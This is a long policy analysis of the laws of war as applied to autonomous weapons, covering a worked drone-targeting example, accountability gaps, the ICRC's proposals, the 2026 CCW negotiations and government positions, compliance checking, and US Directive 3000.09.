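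Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but whether their deaths would be "excessive" is a question of values. The attacker must also count indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. A commander can make this judgement before launch if every possible strike would be on an isolated radar in a desert. In a city, the harm may depend on which street the weapon strikes, which the commander doesn't know before launch.

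Article 57 requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, including verifying the target and warning civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of both military and humanitarian needs. An attacker who takes these precautions and still makes a mistake hasn't broken the rule. But the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from taking any of them. An army may have to use a piloted drone that someone can call back instead, if that is feasible.

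States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. By Sari's account, Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the British manual forbids one only in cases of "substantial doubt". France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. None of these standards is a number an engineer could copy into a program, so someone has to set the confidence level at which the software may strike.

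Under the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed in 1899, people remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted. It is the most natural legal basis for the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill, however accurate it becomes. But it gives a commander almost no help in deciding whether to launch a particular drone.

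### A drone that hunts pickup trucks

Suppose a rural district has 200 ordinary pickup trucks of the same model. Enemy soldiers drive 20 of them, and civilians drive the other 180. An army has a drone that can search for six hours without a radio link and destroy one truck. The drone recognises the model perfectly, but it can't tell who is driving or why.

The drone could pass a weapons review, because an army could lawfully use it in a desert where only soldiers drive. The reviewers should record that it is unsuitable for places with civilian traffic.

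The plan fails the requirement of distinction because nine out of ten trucks that match the target profile are civilian. Even perfect recognition wouldn't help, because the profile describes a truck but not its use. Launching the drone would therefore be an indiscriminate attack.

The army could change the plan in several ways. Suppose five of the 20 military trucks carry rocket launchers. In tests, the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers, perhaps because they are carrying pipes. Suppose the enemy has also closed one stretch of road to civilians, and a civilian truck strays onto it about once every two hours.

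| Limit | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attack only trucks with a rocket launcher | Across the district, the civilian share of matching trucks falls from 90% to 29% |
| Area | Search only the closed road, just after reconnaissance has found no civilians there | No civilian trucks are in the area at launch |
| Duration | Search for ten minutes instead of six hours | The chance that a civilian truck enters falls from 95% to 8% |

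Changing only the target type is not enough. The drone would find on average 4.5 launchers and 1.8 civilian trucks in the district, so about two matches in seven would be wrong. That might just pass Norway's test, but it is hard to call reasonable certainty. With all three limits, the chance that a civilian truck enters the area and the software mistakes it for a launcher is less than one in a thousand, if the test results hold in battle. The commander could then reasonably conclude that whatever the drone attacks will be a lawful target.

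Next, the commander must judge proportionality by comparing the harm to civilians with the value of destroying one launcher, not the value of winning the war. Because the drone might strike anywhere on the road, the commander has to consider the harm at the place where a strike would be worst for civilians, not the average harm along the road. If the road passes a clinic, the commander should exclude that part of it.

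If a radio link would work, an operator should watch the drone and be able to cancel the strike. If not, the drone should disable itself after ten minutes. The army should also limit the number of drones. If it sends 50 drones after five launchers, any drones left once the launchers are gone can find only false matches.

An army might want to drop the launcher requirement, arguing that every truck on a closed road is military. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an autonomous weapon strikes only military objectives unless its targets are limited to objects that are military by nature. A plain pickup is military only by its use, and one carrying a fleeing family down the closed road would look just like one carrying soldiers. Other lawyers would accept the plan if the road was reliably empty of civilians. Existing law doesn't clearly settle the question.

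### Who is responsible for the deaths?

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge, which means wanting to cause a result or being aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I instead uses "wilfully", which some international judges have read to include recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.

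Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop other people's crimes. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or should have concluded from information they had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation, and they did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. A machine has no intentions and can't commit a crime, so it isn't a subordinate in this sense. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore fear that a machine could kill civilians unlawfully without anyone being guilty. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition told negotiators that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

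The usual view is that the people who deploy a weapon remain liable for what it does. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems takes this view, holding states and individuals responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

This reply works well for a deliberate massacre. If a commander sends drones into a town with instructions to attack anything that matches a profile, and the profile fits any person, the commander intends to kill civilians. It makes no legal difference that software chose which ones. Technicians who knowingly prepared the drones could be guilty of helping. A general who knew about the plan and did nothing would be guilty under command responsibility, because the commander and technicians are human subordinates. As with other massacres, the difficulty is proving what these people knew and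 getting them before a court.

Criminal law works less well for an unforeseen failure. Suppose the drone in the truck example passes realistic tests, the commander imposes all three limits, and an unknown software fault sends it into a farmhouse. Nobody intended the deaths or knew they would happen, so there is probably no war crime. The same is true when a properly maintained artillery shell falls short, and few people think the gunner should go to prison. The families have a strong claim to an explanation and compensation, but punishing someone who took every reasonable precaution would not make the next attack safer.

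Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees such a gap in the July 2026 strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because the Russian operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. But a court could also ask whether the petrol station was a lawful target. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, although one that supplies an army may be a military objective. If this one was civilian and the operators knew it, they intended an unlawful attack before the drone took off, even if they didn't intend these three deaths. If it was a lawful target, a court would have to examine whether they took enough care when they sent an experimental weapon over a city.

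The more serious gap is that using many machines can make civilian deaths more predictable without necessarily making anyone guilty of them. Suppose tests show that a drone hits the wrong object on one flight in 20, and a commander sends 200 of them over inhabited villages. On any one flight, the commander knows only that civilians might die, which may not be enough to convict under the Rome Statute. Over 200 flights, about ten wrong strikes are likely and at least one is almost certain. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, and it is uncertain whether a court would add up the risks of 200 attacks.

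States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91, a state answers for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. This avoids the problem of proving intent, but the state must still have broken a rule. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, as well as liability for the companies that build them. Company liability seems sensible where a manufacturer hides a known fault, but less fair where an army ignores the manufacturer's instructions.

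### The ICRC's proposals

In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the latest draft text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and set out what the ICRC wanted to keep or add. It doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Its three main demands are:

- **No weapons that target people.** States could not develop or use an autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
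- **No unpredictable weapons.** States could not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The draft already contained this rule, and the ICRC wanted to keep it.
- **Only military objectives by nature.** Autonomous weapons could attack tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, but not civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law. Someone who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering when the drone arrives. A large number of drones that can't recognise injury or surrender might leave no survivors. The law forbids fighting on the basis that no one will survive, even when everyone under attack is a soldier. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police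 forces, criminals and terrorists. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC's president, in a joint appeal with the UN secretary-general that month, described machines targeting humans as a "moral red line".

Because this ban depends on what triggers a weapon rather than whom it kills, a drone could still attack a tank with a crew inside. The wording would also seem to allow software that recognises people in order to hold fire. The ban would forbid the Russian drone project in which "person" was one of the target categories, but not the piloted attacks in Kherson, which are already unlawful.

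The restriction to military objectives by nature addresses the problem in the truck example. The ICRC describes a bus that soldiers use for a while and then return to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank rarely changes status in this way, but it may be parked beside a block of flats, so the proportionality rule would still be needed. The ICRC's earlier position paper went further, calling for autonomous weapons to be kept out of places where civilians are present. The August paper does not propose adding that limit to the draft, although the limit would probably save more civilians than a rule about target types.

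### The view that existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and other countries oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Their argument has some merit. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific target, and a commander who ignores those rules might ignore new ones too. A permanent ban could also outlaw a future weapon that protects people better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin hopes such a weapon will be developed.

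The truck example shows the weakness of relying on existing law alone. Its broad standards forbid the original plan, but lawyers could disagree in good faith about a revised one, and each army judges its own cases. A specific ban would be easier to check. Investigators who recover a drone can look for "person" in its list of targets, as they found the object categories in the Zaporizhzhia drone, but they can't tell from the wreckage how much doubt an officer had. A simple ban would also forbid some attacks that would have harmed no civilians, such as one on soldiers in an empty desert. An army could still attack those soldiers with weapons that people aim, so for attacks on people that drawback seems worth accepting.

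The case for limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature is less clear. Armies often hide weapons and troops in civilian vehicles and buildings, and would have more reason to do so if autonomous weapons could never attack them there. But a person could still select these targets for a semi-autonomous weapon.

### What human judgement and control would mean

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, under the draft, a person in a responsible chain of command must assess the legal obligations, and users must limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The system must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and users must be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable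 itself. According to Sari, a June 2026 version adds that none of this implies constant direct control by a person.

The phrase can still be read in two ways. It could mean that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable if the attack complies with the law, or that only people may make some legal judgements, however good the software becomes.

The ICRC takes the second view. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a person must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Control therefore consists largely of limits tight enough to make this judgement possible. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

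Sari objects that this misunderstands the duty to verify a target, which has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that decision covers. At launch there is no particular truck to confirm, so the machine must complete the last part. If the law allowed only people to verify targets, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which even the ICRC doesn't believe.

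For narrow missions, the ICRC reasonably answers that someone who knows that everything capable of triggering a weapon is a lawful target doesn't need to know which target it will hit. The machine only has to establish a fact, such as whether a signal comes from a hostile radar. But Sari is right that questions of fact and law can't always be separated, and that a judgement made at launch can go out of date. This objection is stronger for longer missions and busier areas.

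Sari argues that an army could let a machine do all four parts of verification if the machine is accurate enough and waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage. People would still choose the categories of target, set the required level of certainty and answer for the result. Proportionality is harder to delegate. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't judge it, so the weapon would have to send its images to a person who can decide, or break off the attack whenever it detects civilians nearby. Breaking off is safer for civilians only if the weapon is good at detecting them.

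The two views lead to similar results when a person has time to check the target. Sari accepts that the law requires people to verify a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine. The views differ most on fast attacks, where an army would say it can't wait. The ICRC would have the army limit the mission or choose another weapon, while Sari would let the machine proceed if it met the legal standard.

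Neither the draft nor the ICRC's additions would cover decision-support systems, because those systems don't apply force. An officer who approves names from a list like Lavender's would have only the existing duty to do everything feasible to verify each target. A 20-second check is very unlikely to meet that duty if the target is a man asleep at home and the army can wait an hour.

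## The treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention's existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which keeps the main military powers in the talks because the others can't outvote them, but also lets any one party block a proposal. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, notes that the parties have not agreed on a new weapons law in 30 years.

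Most supporters of new rules favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating how armies use the rest. The United States accepts this approach but opposes new binding rules. The dispute is therefore mainly about which weapons to ban, how strict the regulation should be, and whether any of the rules should be legally binding.

The talks began as informal meetings. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people, not machines, remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations later proposed options ranging from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that let opponents of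 a treaty take part without accepting that there would be one.

### The text of September 2026

The group agreed on its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock so that the meeting officially ended on the 4th. The report is not binding, but it is the first detailed text on autonomous weapons that all the parties have accepted.

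The table compares the full draft of December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS with the September text. The last column is based on delegates' descriptions in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and a summary by Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons it covers | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Much the same, with more emphasis on what a system "is capable of" |
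| Weapons that can't comply with the laws of war | A ban on using them | Restrictions remain, in weaker language |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | A ban on using them | No ban |
| Making, buying and transferring weapons that can't comply | States must refrain, except for training and countermeasures | No rule |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law, with a list of measures | Needed to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict, with fewer measures |
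| Significant changes to a mission | The weapon can't make them without human intervention | No requirement for human authorisation |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | States should carry one out | No requirement |
| Ethical considerations | Users should give them due regard | No mention |
| Bias and responsibility | Measures against bias; people remain responsible | Both remain |

The definition is stronger than the rest of the text. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch read out an agreed understanding of it. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group declined to adopt proposals based on the purpose its designers had in mind. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself would therefore count as autonomous even if its maker intends an operator to choose every target. US policy could class the same drone as semi-autonomous.

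In den Bosch also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they identify the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would almost certainly count as autonomous by this test, because its software held a list of object types.

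Such a broad definition was probably easier for governments to accept because it creates few duties. Turkey, for example, stated for the record that it considers the definition purely descriptive. If the next text contains real restrictions, governments will have a stronger reason to argue over which of their weapons it covers.

The best-known deletions concern four properties of a weapon: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability lets a commander know in advance how a weapon will behave, and traceability lets investigators reconstruct afterwards why it attacked. All four were in the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC had urged states to preserve. The December draft uses none of these words, but it does require users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all previous drafts had included predictability, reliability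 and traceability.

The argument for deleting the terms was partly legal. At the meeting on 3 September, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms in the laws of war (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). The United States wanted the text to separate existing law from everything else. This is a good reason not to present predictability as a settled legal duty, but a weaker reason to remove it altogether, because the group could have recommended it, as the December draft did with testing and training.

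IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked campaigners to leave. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. It reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Taken literally, that requirement would have outlawed autonomous weapons, because no person reviews the individual targets these weapons attack. The December draft required only that a person assess the legal obligations raised by a weapon's targeting, and the Post may have been describing a version of that duty.

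A day before the final session, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some states had rejected the word "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The text therefore does not address the spread of autonomous weapons, although Armenia had wanted it to.

Human Rights Watch objects that the final text narrows the relevant law from all international law to the laws of war. The summary by In den Bosch refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than the laws of war because some human rights law still applies in war.

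### The November conference

Before the CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The General Assembly's resolution the previous year had asked the parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

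General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and states that vote for negotiations do not necessarily support a binding treaty. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules, 33 fewer than later voted for the resolution. By September, 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW supported moving to negotiations, but a majority cannot start them because the CCW decides by consensus.

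For the next stage, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States proposed a five-year process that would produce a non-binding text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, joining the debate.

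The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported from Geneva. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Other accounts give the word as "elaborate".

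Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is a modest advance, because the group's task has changed from listing what an instrument might contain to producing one. But the group must still work by consensus, so any state that weakened the text in September can do so again in 2028, and can also prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

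The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. Nakamitsu regretted this omission at a time when wars are killing more civilians.

### What governments want, and why

Russia considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to decide what form human control should take. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. In Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy adds that Moscow fears a treaty on "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already use. He compares a rushed treaty to the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which he thinks changed little in practice.

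The worry about existing systems is reasonable, since even a ship's defensive gun may fit the September definition. But negotiators could address it by exempting certain systems, as the December draft expressly allowed. The demand that each state choose its own form of control is harder to reconcile with any common rules. Campaigners suspect that Russia also wants to avoid scrutiny of its own autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a compromise.

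The United States also considers existing law sufficient, but is more interested in explaining how to apply it. In September it asked for several more years of work, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and a voluntary exchange of information about national practice. Two diplomats told Reuters that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft. One of the diplomats saw this as a sign that it wanted consensus.

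Israel voted against the October resolution. According to Kozyulin, Israel holds that whether a weapon is lawful depends on the circumstances of its use and the part people play, as well as on its autonomy. Few lawyers would disagree. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but the seven states that led the call for negotiations weren't proposing such a ban.

Turkey was unusually explicit in telling the expert group that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty or the basis for one. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it accepted "must" in the text only where the word reflects a state's existing obligations. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

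India doesn't want rules to stigmatise new technologies or hold back legitimate research, and says that countries face different threats. In September it supported a mandate that allowed plenty of time for further deliberation. It also opposes a second set of rules outside the CCW. The philanthropic group Lex International named India as one of the main opponents of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

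China's position is the least clear. It abstained in October, but it told the September meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the convention. The Guardian listed it among the states open to a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, described this to the AFP news agency as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can present itself as more cooperative than the United States without promising anything, because Russian and American opposition makes it unlikely that China will have to act on its stated support.

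Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference launch negotiations. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on traceability, predictability and bias. Panama doubted that it was worth paying for a group that would repeat ten years of debate, and suggested that any such group meet for at most five days.

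The ICRC agreed with the seven that states could settle the remaining questions during negotiations, including whether to adopt its own proposals to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said the group had done its job. After the conference, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

### Other routes to an agreement

Supporters of a treaty could act before 2028. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number needed at 65. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would be enough if nearly all of them were willing to use this route. But the convention requires such a conference to adopt protocols the same way states adopted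 the convention itself, which was by consensus. A majority could start the negotiations, but Russia might still be able to block the result.

A treaty outside the CCW would avoid that problem. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the convention's talks and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Governments could also go through the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote. Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reports that In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might take such a route if the CCW fails.

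Moving the talks to another forum would probably leave out the countries that matter most. Singapore argued in September that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but opposes moving the talks. The campaign Stop Killer Robots replies that states which value international law should go ahead without the rest, so that a few opponents can't waste years of work.

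The major powers' record on voluntary commitments makes it doubtful that patience would eventually bring them into a treaty, which weakens Singapore's objection. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in 2023, produce non-binding declarations on military AI. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Spain hosted it, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign the joint declaration even though it was non-binding, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

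Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the automation bias experiment with 9,000 participants, drew a different lesson from the summit. He warned that UN negotiations could become increasingly disconnected from what armies are doing. That is a danger if most of the armies concerned are outside the agreement, but also if the talks go on for many more years.

The United States had been more willing to make voluntary commitments in 2023, when it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it. They agreed to review the legality of weapons, test and monitor AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration improves on the Geneva text by covering military AI in general, including software that recommends targets. But nobody can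 enforce it, and Russia and China did not join.

The General Assembly has also begun to discuss military AI more broadly. One of two resolutions from 2025 asked the secretary-general to arrange a three-day meeting of states in 2026. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States and China, the two largest military powers in AI, may prefer to talk privately. During the November conference, the United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week. An understanding between them could restrain the countries with the most advanced systems, but other governments would have no say in it and might never see its terms.

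### Could anyone check compliance?

Autonomous weapons are much harder to check than missile silos, which inspectors can count, or chemical plants, where they can take samples. This is because two drones with the same hardware may differ only in their software. One attacks the vehicle its pilot has marked, while the other searches for vehicles by itself. An army could show inspectors the first kind and turn it into the second within hours by updating the software.

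Suppose a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, and a state secretly loaded such software on 100 of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who examined 50 drones at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation. If they examined 300, the chance would rise to 95%. Sampling could therefore detect violations present on the day of the inspection, if the state showed inspectors all its drones and let them read the software. A clean result would be little evidence of what the drones were running a week later.

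Few armies would allow such an inspection, because the software would reveal what a drone can recognise and, more usefully to an enemy, what it can't. The title of Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the difficulty, and Turkey's refusal to share source code shows that it already affects the talks. The December draft provided for no inspections. It only encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews, and let them withhold anything sensitive for security or commercial reasons.

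A drone's hardware offers some clues, such as the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia, but inspectors couldn't tell from it how the drone chooses its target. They would learn even less about human control, because a control room could have one operator per drone during a visit and one per hundred drones in battle.

Investigating suspicious strikes afterwards may be more realistic. A treaty could require armies to keep a secure record of what each weapon was set to attack, where and for how long, and to show it to investigators when civilians die. Investigators would need to see only the settings for one attack, which would reveal far less than the source code. A state could still withhold or falsify the record, but investigators could compare it with files from the wreckage if those were readable. Traceability, which the negotiators removed in September, would have been the natural basis for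 such a rule.

States have sometimes agreed to bans that nobody could verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale for years. A ban on certain autonomous weapons would be open to the same cheating, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. But the ban would still give a programmer told to add "person" to a target list a clear rule to cite when refusing the order or reporting it to outsiders.

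## Military doctrine and limits built into weapons

While governments negotiate, armed forces write their own rules for autonomous weapons. The best known are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Armed forces can adopt such rules without waiting for other countries to agree, but they can also change them alone, and the United States is now preparing to change its directive.

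### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the same service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a person doesn't have to approve each target. An officer who studies an area and then launches a drone that picks its own target there could therefore meet the requirement.

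The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, said so to reporters when it came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Instead, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before soldiers can use them in operations. The Department of Defense exempts three groups from this senior review:

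- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision and fire only at objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

An autonomous weapon meant to attack people falls outside all three exemptions, so it is allowed only if senior officials approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver.

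Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for unexpected emergent behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Before approving its use, the senior officials must verify that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour, and that someone will watch for changes that could make the weapon unsafe. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate, leaving officials to work out minimum standards of reliability.

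Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the Pentagon follows its own rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, and officials from four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's guidelines on responsible AI (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent 300. But in February the office that teaches those guidelines had only three of its ten posts filled, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

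The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, including software like Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This seems sensible, at least for testing, because a reviewer who had examined only the Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab would have found nothing wrong with them.

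### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. No new version was public by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. No release had been reported by early December either, so nobody outside the government can say what will change. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

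The White House argues that earlier administrations' bureaucracy kept good technology from American soldiers, while rival countries developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. A slow review does harm if it leaves soldiers using less accurate weapons. But the argument assumes that the new weapon is better, and the tests are supposed to establish whether it is.

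Another argument for speed is that people may be too slow for future wars. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That may be accurate now, but the doctrine is about what future wars may require.

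The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set October 2027 as its start date (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team preparing the command is to design a new way of buying weapons, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

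A week after Trump ordered the rushed update, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to more deaths among American soldiers, allied forces and civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. He also feared that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident by interfering with a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This military argument for caution may persuade officers who don't see civilian protection as their main concern, but it applies less to a war in a hostile country, where the United States has no bases to lose.

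NSPM-11 still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a drone that has no radio link. If the new directive applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, it would be tougher than the current one, but the White House probably doesn't intend that.

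A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacted this, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own, but it would still decide what counts as appropriate.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

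A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge the danger to civilians in advance, and until 2025 the Pentagon had specialists who could help. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin set up their programme in 2022 after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) explains that the staff watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would do.

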